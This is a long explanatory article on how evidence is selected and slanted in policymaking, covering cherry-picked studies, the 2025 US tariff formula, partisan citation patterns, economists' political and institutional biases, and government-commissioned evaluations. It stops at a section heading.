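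Few studies directly observe officials at work. Kelly and Pande (2025), in *Understanding the use of evidence in policymaking*, found that research on how to increase the use of evidence relies heavily on policymakers' self-reports and covers economic policy much less than health. Much of the newest work still uses hypothetical choices. In The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026), 1,713 American local policymakers compared pairs of hypothetical programme evaluations. Such experiments can show which features of a study officials like, but not whether they would adopt the programme.

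### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the participants had to do different things. Slides from the World Bank (2025) distinguish between having evidence, being able to interpret it, and being willing and able to act on it. The Danish councillors had to interpret a table, and could stop as soon as a first impression suited them. The Brazilian officials received a study's result as a single number, so they only had to decide how far to believe it. The American cities had to act, and their officials could understand a trial but still keep sending the old letter.

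The topics also differed in how contested they were. Private provision of public services has divided Danish parties for decades, whereas a mayor can start sending tax reminders without offending many supporters. This difference fits the neutral-label results, in which politics did not affect how councillors read the figures. But councillors also misread tables about road maintenance, a less political service, so even a mild preference may distort how they read figures that take some effort to understand.

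Whether a government already has a policy also matters, though the effect varies. A mayor who has never sent reminder letters has nothing to defend and may gain some tax revenue. In the American cities, an existing letter made change easier because staff only had to edit it. But an existing programme may be harder to give up when the evidence is bad. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* describes a large trial which found that a widely used programme did not work. Policymakers had been too optimistic about the programme and lowered their estimates when they saw the result, but they also became less keen on running experiments.

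This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same officials both contested and uncontested evidence and tracking how they use it. A minister is most likely to weigh evidence badly after announcing a contested policy, when they have both a view to defend and a reputation to lose. The experiments here provide little direct evidence about this case, because most of their participants were councillors, mayors or agency staff.

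## How can sound studies mislead when someone chooses which to cite?

A minister who has already announced a policy needs studies to defend it, and can often find honest, competent ones. If the minister picks them for their results, people can read every one correctly and still end up believing something false. This can happen even if the minister, like many readers, favours agreeable studies without noticing.

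### Three studies out of twenty

Suppose twenty teams study a policy that has no effect. Each does honest work and publishes an estimate with a standard error of 1, which means the estimate is typically off by about 1 through chance. Roughly half the estimates will be above zero. The three highest, and therefore most favourable, will on average be 1.87, 1.41 and 1.13, which gives a mean of about 1.47.

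An adviser shows the minister only those three studies. Pooling three independent estimates reduces the standard error to 1 ÷ √3, or 0.58. If the minister treats them as all the evidence, the z-score (the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero) is 1.47 ÷ 0.58, or about 2.5. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its z-score is above 1.96. Three studies picked at random would give a result this far from zero only about 1 per cent of the time. An opponent could use the three least favourable studies to make an equally convincing case that the policy does harm.

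More research makes this easier. The best three of a hundred such studies would average about 2.2, with a z-score of 3.8.

A minister who knew how the adviser had chosen the studies could correct for it. The best three of twenty average 1.47 when the policy does nothing and 2.47 when its true effect is 1, so the minister could simply subtract 1.47. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that selection can even make evidence more informative if the reader anticipates it, for example when errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. With such errors, the best of twenty studies varies by chance only about half as much as a study picked at random. But a minister who wrongly guessed that there were only six studies would subtract 0.70, and would still credit a useless policy with an effect of 0.77.

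### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each gave a reason to expect people to see through such omissions. Suppose a minister has one evaluation of a training scheme, with a score from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent), and every score is equally likely. The minister can publish it or say nothing. If the public took silence to mean an average score of 3, a minister with a 4 or 5 would publish. Silence would then imply a score of 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so a minister with a 3 would publish as well. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a minister with a 2 would also publish, and the public can take silence to mean a 1.

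Economists call this process unravelling. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) explains that it happens because, in any group that stays silent, somebody has better evidence than the group's average and would gain by revealing it.

The argument requires that publishing costs nothing and that the public can check the score, knows what the minister wants it to believe, and knows that the evaluation exists. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails when people are unsure how much evidence somebody has and that person cannot prove they have no more. If there is an even chance that nobody ever evaluated the training scheme, the public treats silence as a score of about 2.6, because the minister may have nothing to publish, and a minister with a score of 1 or 2 therefore does better to keep quiet.

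Research on a policy usually resembles this second case, since few readers know how many studies exist. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) derives the selector's best strategy, which is roughly to claim a somewhat inflated result and then supply a large body of evidence that looks as it would if the claim were true. In the twenty-study example, the adviser would add a few mediocre results to the good ones. A reference list that includes some unfavourable studies may therefore still be a biased selection.

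Laboratory evidence broadly supports the theory. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, had some participants try to influence others with verifiable evidence chosen from a larger pool. They found that which evidence people showed mattered more than how much they concealed. A public register of all studies under way would help readers by letting them count the missing ones.

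### A propagandist who never lies

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of what happens when nobody corrects for how studies were selected. They based it on the American tobacco industry. In 1954, the industry's research committee sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

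In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. In each round, those who favour the new treatment test it on a number of patients, share the results with colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers do no research. They start out doubtful about the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees all the results but passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly. Every result is real, yet in many versions of the model the scientists became more than 99 per cent sure that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it was not.

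Suppose 20 scientists each test the new treatment on 10 patients, it works 55 per cent of the time, and everybody knows that the true rate is either 55 or 45 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a study then depends on its successes minus its failures. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so its weight is +1. But about 26 per cent of studies will have fewer than five successes, with an average weight of −3. Each round of 20 studies produces about five of these, with a total weight of about −16. A policymaker who receives all five must also listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists for their beliefs to move towards the truth on average.

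This calculation counts a misleading study twice if the policymaker receives it from both a scientist and the propagandist. If the policymaker notices the repetition, nine scientists are enough. When Weatherall and colleagues removed double counting from their simulations, the propagandist also became weaker but could still mislead.

Larger studies help more because fewer of them point the wrong way. With 100 patients each, about 13 per cent of studies would do so, and with 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand would. A fixed research budget is therefore harder for a propagandist to exploit if it funds a few large studies rather than many small ones. Adding scientists can make matters worse if policymakers still listen to the same number, because the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning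 journalist who reported one result from each side in every round. This never made policymakers' beliefs more accurate than reporting two results at random, and it often slowed policymakers in reaching the truth.

Weatherall and colleagues call their policymakers rational because they follow Bayes' rule. But these policymakers never ask why everything the propagandist sends them points the same way, the question behind Milgrom and Grossman's argument. The model therefore shows how far selection misleads trusting readers, and real ministers may be more suspicious. Suspicion can also backfire. Weatherall and colleagues cite earlier work in which apparently sensible rules for discounting unreliable sources left people permanently divided.

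### Why consult a biased adviser?

The political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) showed in *The value of biased information* that, under some reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker should prefer advisers who share their leanings, even if biased advice is no cheaper than any other. The central reason, given by Myers (1998) in *When biased advice is a good thing*, is that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns of trouble in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

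Suppose a minister is 90 per cent sure that a tariff would do good. A neutral adviser judges tariffs correctly 80 per cent of the time. If this adviser opposes the tariff, the minister should still think it 69 per cent likely to do good and will impose it anyway, so the advice is useless. Another adviser loves tariffs and recommends every good one and half of the bad ones. If even this adviser is opposed, the tariff must be bad. Consulting the enthusiast raises the minister's chance of deciding correctly from 90 to 95 per cent.

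A minister can learn from the enthusiast's advice only because the enthusiast sometimes says no. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model recommends the same thing whatever the evidence, so nobody can learn from the recommendation. The minister also has to know which way the adviser leans, so an adviser's bias does the most harm when the advice looks like a neutral list of references.

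### The tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on nearly all of America's trading partners. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) explained how it had calculated them in *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*. For each country, it looked for the tariff that would bring the American trade deficit with that country to zero:

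tariff = (imports − exports) ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent, and φ is the share of a tariff that passes into import prices. USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. The administration then halved the result and applied a minimum tariff of 10 per cent.

Suppose the United States sells a country 20 and buys 80 from it. To close the gap of 60, imports must fall by 75 per cent, so with ε at 4 their price must rise by 18.75 per cent. If only a quarter of the tariff reaches the import price, the tariff must be 75 per cent, or 37.5 per cent after halving. If 95 per cent of the tariff reaches the import price, a 19.7 per cent tariff is enough, or about 10 per cent after halving.

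To support the lower figure, USTR cited a 2021 paper by Alberto Cavallo, Gita Gopinath, Brent Neiman and Jenny Tang on the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, saying that it had found low "passthrough to retail prices". The paper did find low passthrough at two retailers. But USTR's own definition of φ refers to import prices, and the paper also found that a 20 per cent tariff raised the price importers paid by nearly 19 per cent, a response of about 95 per cent.

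Neiman objected in an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The Trump White House cited my research to justify tariffs* (2025). He did not know where the 25 per cent came from and would have used 95 per cent, which makes the tariffs about a quarter as large. Neiman opposed the policy and had worked at the Treasury until earlier that year, so a supporter of the tariffs might discount his complaint. But two economists at the conservative American Enterprise Institute made the same correction in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense*. Cavallo also said the figure should be close to 100 per cent, according to *Trump's tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations* (Confino, 2025). The correction would have cut Vietnam's rate from 46 to 12.2 per cent.

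AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) quotes an unnamed White House official defending the calculation. The official argued that people choose between a BMW and a Chevrolet by the retail price, so the retail response is the right one to use. The official added that USTR had been cautious in setting ε at 4, because a value of 2 might be more reasonable and would have doubled the tariffs.

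The argument about cars would justify using retail prices throughout the calculation, but not in only half of it. Suppose a 10 per cent tariff raises import prices by 9.5 per cent and shop prices by 2.5 per cent, and imports fall by 38 per cent. Then ε is 4 when measured against import prices and about 15 when measured against shop prices. Either value gives the same tariff when combined with the matching price response, but combining the 4 with the retail response of 0.25 gives a tariff nearly four times as high.

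The point about caution is stronger, because the recent study that USTR cited did estimate a long-run ε near 2. The table shows the result of each choice for the country that sells 80 and buys 20.

| Fall in imports per 1% price rise (ε) | Share of tariff reaching import prices (φ) | Calculated tariff | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 19.7% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 150% | 75% |
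| 2 | 0.95 | 39.5% | 19.7% |

With both changes, the tariff is still only about half the official one. Even with the right numbers, the formula would not serve its purpose. Neiman pointed out that a deficit with one country is no evidence of unfair treatment, because Americans may want more of that country's goods than its people want of American goods. The formula also leaves out how a tariff on Japanese car parts would increase imports from Mexico.

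It is hard to tell whether USTR misread the paper or chose the result it needed. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) notes that 4 times 0.25 is 1, so the two terms cancel out, leaving the deficit divided by imports. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that officials began with that ratio and found numbers to fit it. AEI's Derek Scissors called the calculation "rigged". The White House at first credited the Council of Economic Advisers with the formula, but the council's chairman then said that someone else in the administration had suggested it.

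The White House also published a list of studies that day as proof that tariffs work. Reason's *White House Cites Tariff Reports That Undermine Its Own Claims* (2025) points out that those studies reported higher prices, lower manufacturing output and costly retaliation, so whoever compiled the list was relying on readers not to open them.

### Who paid the tariffs?

The formula had a lasting influence. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) found that the tariffs actually applied in December 2025 still closely tracked each country's 2024 trade surplus with the United States. By then economists could measure who was paying the tariffs.

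| Research | Share of the 2025 tariffs passed into American import prices |
|---|---|
| Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs* | Almost 100% |
| Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* | Nearly 90% |
| Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal | 80 to 100%, with 90% as the main estimate |

Amiti and colleagues published their estimate on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog. According to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, the share fell from 94 per cent in the first eight months of the year to 86 per cent in November. So foreign exporters had begun to absorb somewhat more of the cost, though still a small part of it.

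Trump gave nearly the opposite figure in a *Wall Street Journal* article early in 2026, citing a Harvard Business School study as evidence that foreign producers and middlemen paid at least 80 per cent. Reason (2026) replied that the study had concluded that the tariffs raised retail prices.

Shop prices are easy to confuse with import prices here, as with the formula. Suppose a shirt costs $10 at the border and $40 in a shop, with the rest covering rent, wages and profit. A 20 per cent tariff adds $2. If American shoppers pay all of it, the shop price rises to $42. That is a 5 per cent increase, a quarter of the tariff rate. A small percentage rise in the shop price is therefore no evidence that foreigners are paying the tariff. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein later estimated that about 26 per cent of the 2025 tariff increase passed into consumer prices, which is close to USTR's 0.25 and compatible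 with the 90 per cent at the border.

The White House adviser Peter Navarro made a better argument in *Foreign Countries Bear the Burden of Tariffs* (2026). He points out that the company that pays a tariff to customs may not bear its cost, because the foreign seller may have cut its price. That is true in principle, but Amiti and colleagues had looked for such price cuts and found few. In *The Anti-Tariff Priesthood Strikes Again*, Navarro objects that an estimate that Americans bear 90 per cent of the cost is hard to reconcile with the first Trump tariffs, when, he says, foreign producers absorbed a meaningful share. But the paper that USTR itself had cited put the American share of the cost of the tariffs on China at about 95 per cent.

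Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, went further on 18 February 2026, when he called the New York Fed's study the worst paper in the history of the Federal Reserve system and said that the people associated with it "should presumably be disciplined". His main objection was that it considered prices and ignored the volume of imports. Buchwald, in *Kevin Hassett says Fed researchers should be 'disciplined'*, reports that this was not entirely true, since the study's average tariff rates reflected how purchases had shifted between countries. Import volumes do matter to the total cost of a tariff, but counting them would not obviously help Hassett's case, since Americans who stop buying a product because of a tariff also lose something.

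Michael Strain, an economist at AEI, told Axios that the tariff study's findings agreed with standard economic analysis and with related papers (*Trump's economic adviser says authors of tariff study should be "disciplined"*, 2026). Axios could not tell what Hassett meant by discipline, and the White House does not control the New York Fed. Even so, a threat of punishment, unlike a bad argument, can make economists reluctant to publish the next unwelcome estimate. Neel Kashkari, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, called the remarks another attempt to compromise the Federal Reserve's independence.

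Two days after Hassett spoke, Trump signed an order ending certain tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and introduced a temporary import surcharge under a 1974 trade law. USTR still links to its explanation of the formula.

### Do the two parties cite the same studies?

In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025), Alexander Furnas, who studies how politicians use science, gave the tariffs as an example of an issue on which partisans may cherry-pick. The study behind that remark, *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, covers far more than trade. Furnas, LaPira and Wang traced the scientific papers cited in about 49,000 documents from congressional committees and 191,000 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideology.

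Documents from congressional committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, compared with the 12 to 13 per cent expected if citations had nothing to do with party. Most papers are cited only once and so cannot appear on both sides, but the gap remained among papers with at least two citations. In Congress, 31 per cent of those were cited by both sides, compared with an expected 59 per cent.

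Different interests explain part of this, since the parties hold hearings on different subjects. But the gap was about as large when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair, the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute each wrote about the minimum wage. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both documents. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how a minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only research on employment and labour supply. Someone who read just one of the documents could be well informed about incomes or about jobs, but would have a poor basis for deciding whether to raise the minimum wage.

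Economics is one of the less politically divided subjects. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that both parties cited the same economics papers about half as often as expected, and the same computer science and humanities papers a fifth to a quarter as often as expected. Furnas told Northwestern University that Democrats and Republicans have different goals for tax policy but cite some of the same economists.

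A long list of references can be as selective as a short one, so Democrats' higher rate of citation does not show that they treat evidence more fairly. Trust in scientists may explain some of the difference between the parties. In a survey of about 3,500 political professionals, 96 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Scientists are also mostly Democrats, and may do more research on questions that interest Democratic politicians.

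The small overlap doesn't prove selective citation either, since the two minimum-wage documents may each have covered their own question fairly. A test would have to take a single question, such as the effect on teenage employment, and check whether each side left out studies with unfavorable results. Furnas and colleagues recorded which papers each side cited and their topics, but not whether the papers' results supported the policy.

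## Do economists' politics and employers affect their findings?

An official who fairly cited every relevant study would still pass on any slant in those studies. Economists have political views, and some work for the institutions whose policies they assess.

A researcher can slant a result without falsifying anything, because every study involves dozens of defensible choices. Someone estimating how a minimum wage affects jobs must choose the years, the places to compare, the age groups and the statistical model, and each choice can change the answer. Suppose the minimum wage has no effect, and defensible analyses of the same data give estimates scattered around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of jobs. An economist who reports the first model they try will be right on average. One who expects job losses and keeps trying models until one shows a loss will need only two attempts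 on average, and will report an average loss of 0.8 per cent. Stopping at the first gain instead would produce an average gain of the same size.

An economist who tries a second model only when the first gives an unwelcome answer, and then reports whatever the second shows, will be off by 0.4 per cent on average, yet could easily regard the second try as proper caution. This figure assumes that the models' results are independent. In practice, a small change of method usually gives a similar answer, so the real bias may be smaller.

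### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke tested how much such choices matter by giving 158 researchers, in 71 teams, data from the same international surveys and asking whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The teams first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then analysed the question in their own way. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

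Before the work began, the researchers said whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. The organisers concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in results. Borjas and Breznau (2026) disagreed in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. The organisers' analysis had held constant the kinds of model that teams used. If politics affects results by affecting which model a team picks, holding the model constant removes that effect. A study of whether rain causes road accidents would make the same mistake if it compared only equally wet roads.

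The teams' raw average estimates differed little. Pro-immigration teams averaged 0.014, moderate teams −0.008 and anti-immigration teams −0.019, where a positive number means that immigration increases support for welfare. The teams differed more in how often they found a statistically significant negative effect, which made up 11.9 per cent of anti-immigration teams' estimates and 2.8 per cent of pro-immigration teams'. The gap between the pro- and anti-immigration averages was 0.033, about a quarter of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates. It grew to 0.085, about two-thirds of that distance, when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines.

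Combinations of five choices accounted for 68 per cent of the adjusted gap, though no single choice mattered much. For example, teams could count the immigrants living in a country or those arriving each year, and analyse support for housing, health and other programmes separately or together. They could also include or leave out some countries and the latest survey.

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. They argue that the way Borjas and Breznau coded the variables effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and that these estimates contradicted the theory. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the teams dropped out because the adjustment for discipline compares teams within the same category, and each of the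 four was alone in its category. When the four teams were included, the link between politics and results was no longer statistically significant.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) called the charge of a coding error false and saw no reason to correct their conclusions. They also accused their critics of bias and pointed out that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with all of them.

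How finely to divide disciplines is a matter of judgement, so "error" may be too strong a word. But only nine teams were anti-immigration, and a result that depends on leaving out four teams is fragile. It is also unclear which answer each side wanted. As a reader points out in a comment under the blog post, some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will *reduce* support for welfare. The experiment is good evidence that competent teams can get very different answers from the same data, but weak evidence that politics explains the differences.

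### Guessing economists' politics from their prose

In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) examined published estimates. Few economists state their politics in their papers, so the researchers matched members of the American Economic Association to records of campaign donations and to signatures on petitions, which were mostly about economic policy. They identified the leanings of 2,471 published economists this way, then used those economists' papers to train a computer program to predict politics from phrases. "Child care" and "post-Keynesian" were associated with left-leaning economists, and "rent seeking" and "stock return" with right-leaning ones. Because such phrases mostly reflect an economist's field, the program also took account of each paper's topic. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist, it correctly identified which was which about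 72 per cent of the time.

The researchers then compared these predictions with 237 estimates on politically charged questions, such as how a minimum wage affects jobs or how unions affect productivity. Economists the program placed further right tended to report results that favoured leaving markets alone, and those it placed further left tended to report results that favoured intervention.

Their example is the best tax rate on the highest incomes, for which economists have a standard formula:

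top tax rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5 × *e*)

Here *e* is the percentage by which high earners' taxable income rises when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1 per cent. The average estimate of *e* is 0.31, for which the formula gives a top rate of 68 per cent. Among economists who work on this question, the link with politics implies an *e* of about 0.20 for the one furthest left, which gives a top rate of 77 per cent, and about 0.44 for the one furthest right, which gives 60 per cent.

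Economists' political views might follow their findings instead of shaping them. Someone who keeps finding that taxes discourage work may well move to the right. Jelveh and colleagues therefore predicted politics from only the first half of each economist's papers, and the link between politics and findings remained. They also found no link for 262 estimates on questions with no obvious party line, such as the value of a recreational area. This makes it less likely that right-leaning economists report higher numbers in general.

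The evidence is only a correlation, and it relies on predictions of economists' politics. For the 46 estimates by economists whose donations or petitions revealed their leanings, the relationship was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Economists may also have chosen a method for good reasons that happen to correlate with their politics.

Economists' choice of field also has an innocent explanation, since people study what they know and care about. The program predicts that labour economists lean left and that specialists in finance and macroeconomics lean right. But because of this sorting, the colleagues who review a paper may share its author's leanings. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments, one with psychologists and one with Norwegian researchers, in which reviewers read versions of the same study with different conclusions. In the first, left-leaning reviewers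 preferred the version that flattered left-wing student activists. In the second, reviewers rated the study's design more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left. Reviewers in both experiments judged the method partly by the result, as the Stanford students did when they read about the death penalty.

### Central bankers on their own policy

An employer can have a stake in a result too. After the financial crisis of 2008, central banks bought huge amounts of government bonds and other assets to support the economy, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). They also produce much of the research on whether it worked. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) collected 54 studies of QE's effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

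| | Papers with a central bank author | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak effect on output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Median peak effect on output | 1.53% | 1.00% |
| Average peak effect on prices | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Median peak effect on prices | 1.17% | 0.40% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

Central bankers still found larger effects when Fabo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the purchases, so studying larger programmes does not fully explain the gap. The gap also remained among papers using the same type of model, and among papers published in journals.

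Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, objected that a few extreme estimates drive the comparison. With methods that give such estimates less influence, the gap was less than half as large and could be due to chance. Fabo and colleagues replied, in a paper also called *Fifty Shades of QE*, that most of the extreme estimates come from influential central bank papers in respectable journals. The five papers with the largest effects on output had all appeared in good journals. Publication there is a weak defence of the estimates, because Fabo and colleagues had themselves found that larger effects on output improve a paper's chance of publication. Neither side is detached, since Weale once sat on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates and three of the four economists on Fabo's team had central bank affiliations.

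Fabo and colleagues then tracked the careers of the central bankers who wrote these papers. They found 33 cases in which an author stayed in central banking and recorded a new position within five years. The author rose in rank in 19 cases, fell in 4, and stayed at the same rank in 10. When a paper's estimated effect on output was one standard deviation larger, its author's career change was better by about 0.6 of a rank on average, or just over half the step from economist to senior economist. But this link was no longer statistically significant when Fabo and colleagues included authors with no recorded change, and they found no link between career changes and estimated effects on prices.

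The leaders of Germany's Bundesbank openly criticised quantitative easing. If researchers' findings follow their managers' views, Bundesbank economists should find smaller effects than other central bankers do. Their estimates of the effect on output were on average 0.88 percentage points lower than academics', but only two of their papers contained such an estimate.

Managers at central banks have opportunities to influence research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 17 said managers at least sometimes assign research topics, and 21 said managers at least sometimes review papers before release. But a manager's comments may simply improve a paper. Central banks also know their own policies well and may have better information than outsiders, so their larger estimates could be more accurate. Economists who believe in such policies may also be more likely to join a central bank, in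 which case the gap would exist without any pressure from managers. Fabo and colleagues could not tell which group's estimates were closer to the truth.

### Do expert panels divide by politics?

In 2013, Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl looked for a left-right split in the answers of the Chicago panel of leading economists and did not find one. Such a split would be expected if politics strongly affected what economists believe. The panel agreed almost completely on questions with a large research literature and disagreed more where there was less evidence.

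Jelveh and colleagues later compared the same panel's answers with its members' politics. On questions where one answer reflected more faith in markets, members whose donations, petitions or writing leaned right were more likely to give it. The two results are compatible, since members' answers can lean with their politics without dividing the panel into two camps. But the panel had only about 40 members, and Jelveh and colleagues knew the politics of just 20. By their measure, the panel was also more Democratic than the profession, which makes a split harder to detect.

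In a survey published in 1998, Fuchs and colleagues found a strong correlation between economists' values and their policy positions. This need not reflect bias, because economists can agree about a policy's effects but disagree about whether it is worth its cost, as the Chicago panel did over the 2009 stimulus.

### How large is the slant?

Studies of the same question disagree for many reasons, including differences in country or period and chance variation. The table shows how much of the variation between estimates is associated with economists' politics or employers. The last column converts this into the chance that two studies, one picked at random from each side, would differ in the expected direction. With no slant, that chance would be 50 per cent. The conversion is only a rough guide because it assumes two groups of equal size with bell-shaped distributions of results.

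| Comparison | Share of variation | Chance of the expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted politics and policy estimates (Jelveh and colleagues) | 3–4% | about 60% |
| Views on immigration and estimated effect on support for welfare (Borjas and Breznau) | at most 7% | at most 65% |
| Employer and effect of QE on output (Fabo and colleagues) | 7% | 65% |
| Employer and effect of QE on prices (Fabo and colleagues) | 14% | 72% |

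An economist's politics or employer is therefore a poor predictor of what a single study will find. The figure for politics is probably too low, because the program often misjudges economists' politics. The link grew stronger when Jelveh and colleagues allowed for these errors.

A small slant can matter to someone who reads many studies, because averaging reduces chance errors but not a shared leaning. Suppose left-leaning economists' estimates are on average 0.2 standard deviations too low and right-leaning economists' 0.2 too high, roughly the gap implied by the first row of the table. If three-quarters of the researchers lean left, the average of all their studies will be 0.1 standard deviations too low. Chance would typically move the average of 100 studies by the same amount, but with 1,000 studies its effect would fall to 0.03 while the slant stayed at 0.1. Three to one is close to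 the real balance in economics, where a count of Californian academics that Jelveh and colleagues cite found 2.8 registered Democrats for every Republican, compared with 44 in sociology.

Jelveh and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to results that go against a field's usual leaning, just as advice against a tariff is more convincing when it comes from a tariff enthusiast. But the reader would need a good estimate of the field's slant, and getting one in the example above required assuming that the truth lies midway between the two sides.

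### What preregistration and shared data can do

Preregistration means publishing the plan for a study before seeing its results. In the minimum-wage example, it would make both economists report the first model they tried, which would remove their slants. But an economist could still plan to use a model that they expect to give a welcome answer. A plan is also less convincing when the data are already public, because nobody can be sure that the researcher hasn't already looked at them.

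Nobody in these disputes has measured how much preregistration reduces political slant. Jelveh and colleagues expect preregistration to make individual estimates less political, but think it could also drive scholars into fields where others share their views. Columbia Business School's account of their research includes the more hopeful view that economics is probably ahead of the other social sciences in adopting better research practices.

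Breznau and colleagues published the results of their experiment, which let Auspurg and Brüderl find the four missing teams. Fabo and colleagues also published their dataset. In both cases, the two sides had the same data but did not reach agreement because they disagreed about how to analyse it.

Researchers can also report the results of every reasonable model instead of picking one. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found a link between politics and results in 88 per cent of them, using a fairly loose test of significance. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a link in only three, all close to the version they were criticising. Researchers still have to decide which models are reasonable, which gives them much the same freedom as picking a single model.

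Reviewers can help if they do not know a study's results. In the immigration experiment, researchers rated other teams' models from descriptions, without seeing the results. On a scale where the average was about zero, moderate teams' models scored 0.35, anti-immigration teams' 0.03 and pro-immigration teams' −0.33. The reviewers may have spotted weaker methods, or they may just have disliked unusual methods, which can be sound, but they could not have marked a model down because they disliked its result.

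## How often do governments press the researchers they pay?

Central banks employ the economists who assess their policies, but governments also hire university researchers and consultants to find out whether a policy works. Officials can influence such a study at every stage, from the choice of topic to the date of publication. *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group, 2014) examines how often they do so in Britain. Staff and students at the London School of Economics emailed 357 academics who had recently worked on government studies, and just over 200 answered. The results cover only academics because researchers at commercial firms had not replied to earlier approaches.

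### Choosing the topic and the question

A government can avoid bad news about a policy by never evaluating it. Asked whether government often takes risks in commissioning research that might expose a policy's shortcomings, 49 per cent of the academics disagreed and 31 per cent agreed. But the group also read 215 published reports, and 71 per cent dealt with pilots or policies less than three years old. Ministers were therefore mostly paying for studies that were likely to reflect on their own performance. They could not always avoid this, because the Treasury makes evaluation a condition of many large programmes.

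Officials also choose who does the research. The published reports by the government's own researchers were positive about the policy in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for private consultants and 52 per cent for university academics. These differences could be due to chance.

The wording of the question can bias a study even if the researchers do everything properly. Suppose a ministry runs a training scheme for unemployed people. It could ask whether trainees liked the course, or whether the course got more people into work than spending the same money on help with job applications. The first question will probably get a more favourable answer. In the survey, reports were much more likely to support the policy when government had helped to set the question.

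| Who set the research questions | Number of reports | Share supporting the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 80 | 50% |
| Government and researchers together | 44 | 57% |
| Researchers | 43 | 23% |

This was the clearest link in the survey, and chance alone would produce one as strong less than once in a thousand times. It does not prove that officials chose questions to get favourable answers. A department may write precise questions when a policy is well defined and going well, and leave the questions to academics when it does not know what is going wrong. Academics may also prefer questions that expose faults, so 23 per cent is not necessarily what a neutral question would produce. Jointly written questions did not lead to fewer supportive reports than questions written by government alone, which suggests that officials' control over the question is not the whole explanation.

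### Samples and comparison groups

Suppose 60 per cent of trainees find work within six months, compared with 55 per cent of similar people who did not take the course. The course has raised employment by 5 percentage points. Without a comparison group, the researchers can report only that 60 per cent of trainees found work, and many readers will credit the course with all of it. If officials insist on a comparison with people who have been out of work for years, of whom 30 per cent find jobs, the course will appear to have raised employment by 30 points.

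Some of the academics described interference of this kind. One said officials had refused to allow a realistic control group in an experiment, which made the result worthless. Another said officials had completely changed a sample of case studies, so that it was more likely to include people sympathetic to the policy. These examples come from interviews and from comments that respondents chose to add, so they don't show how often officials interfere.

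A tight budget can weaken a study in the same way without anyone intending it, because asking participants whether they are satisfied costs less than following a control group. Forty-seven per cent of the academics thought that keeping costs down played too large a part in government's choice of research, and 23 per cent disagreed.

### Supervision, drafts and publication

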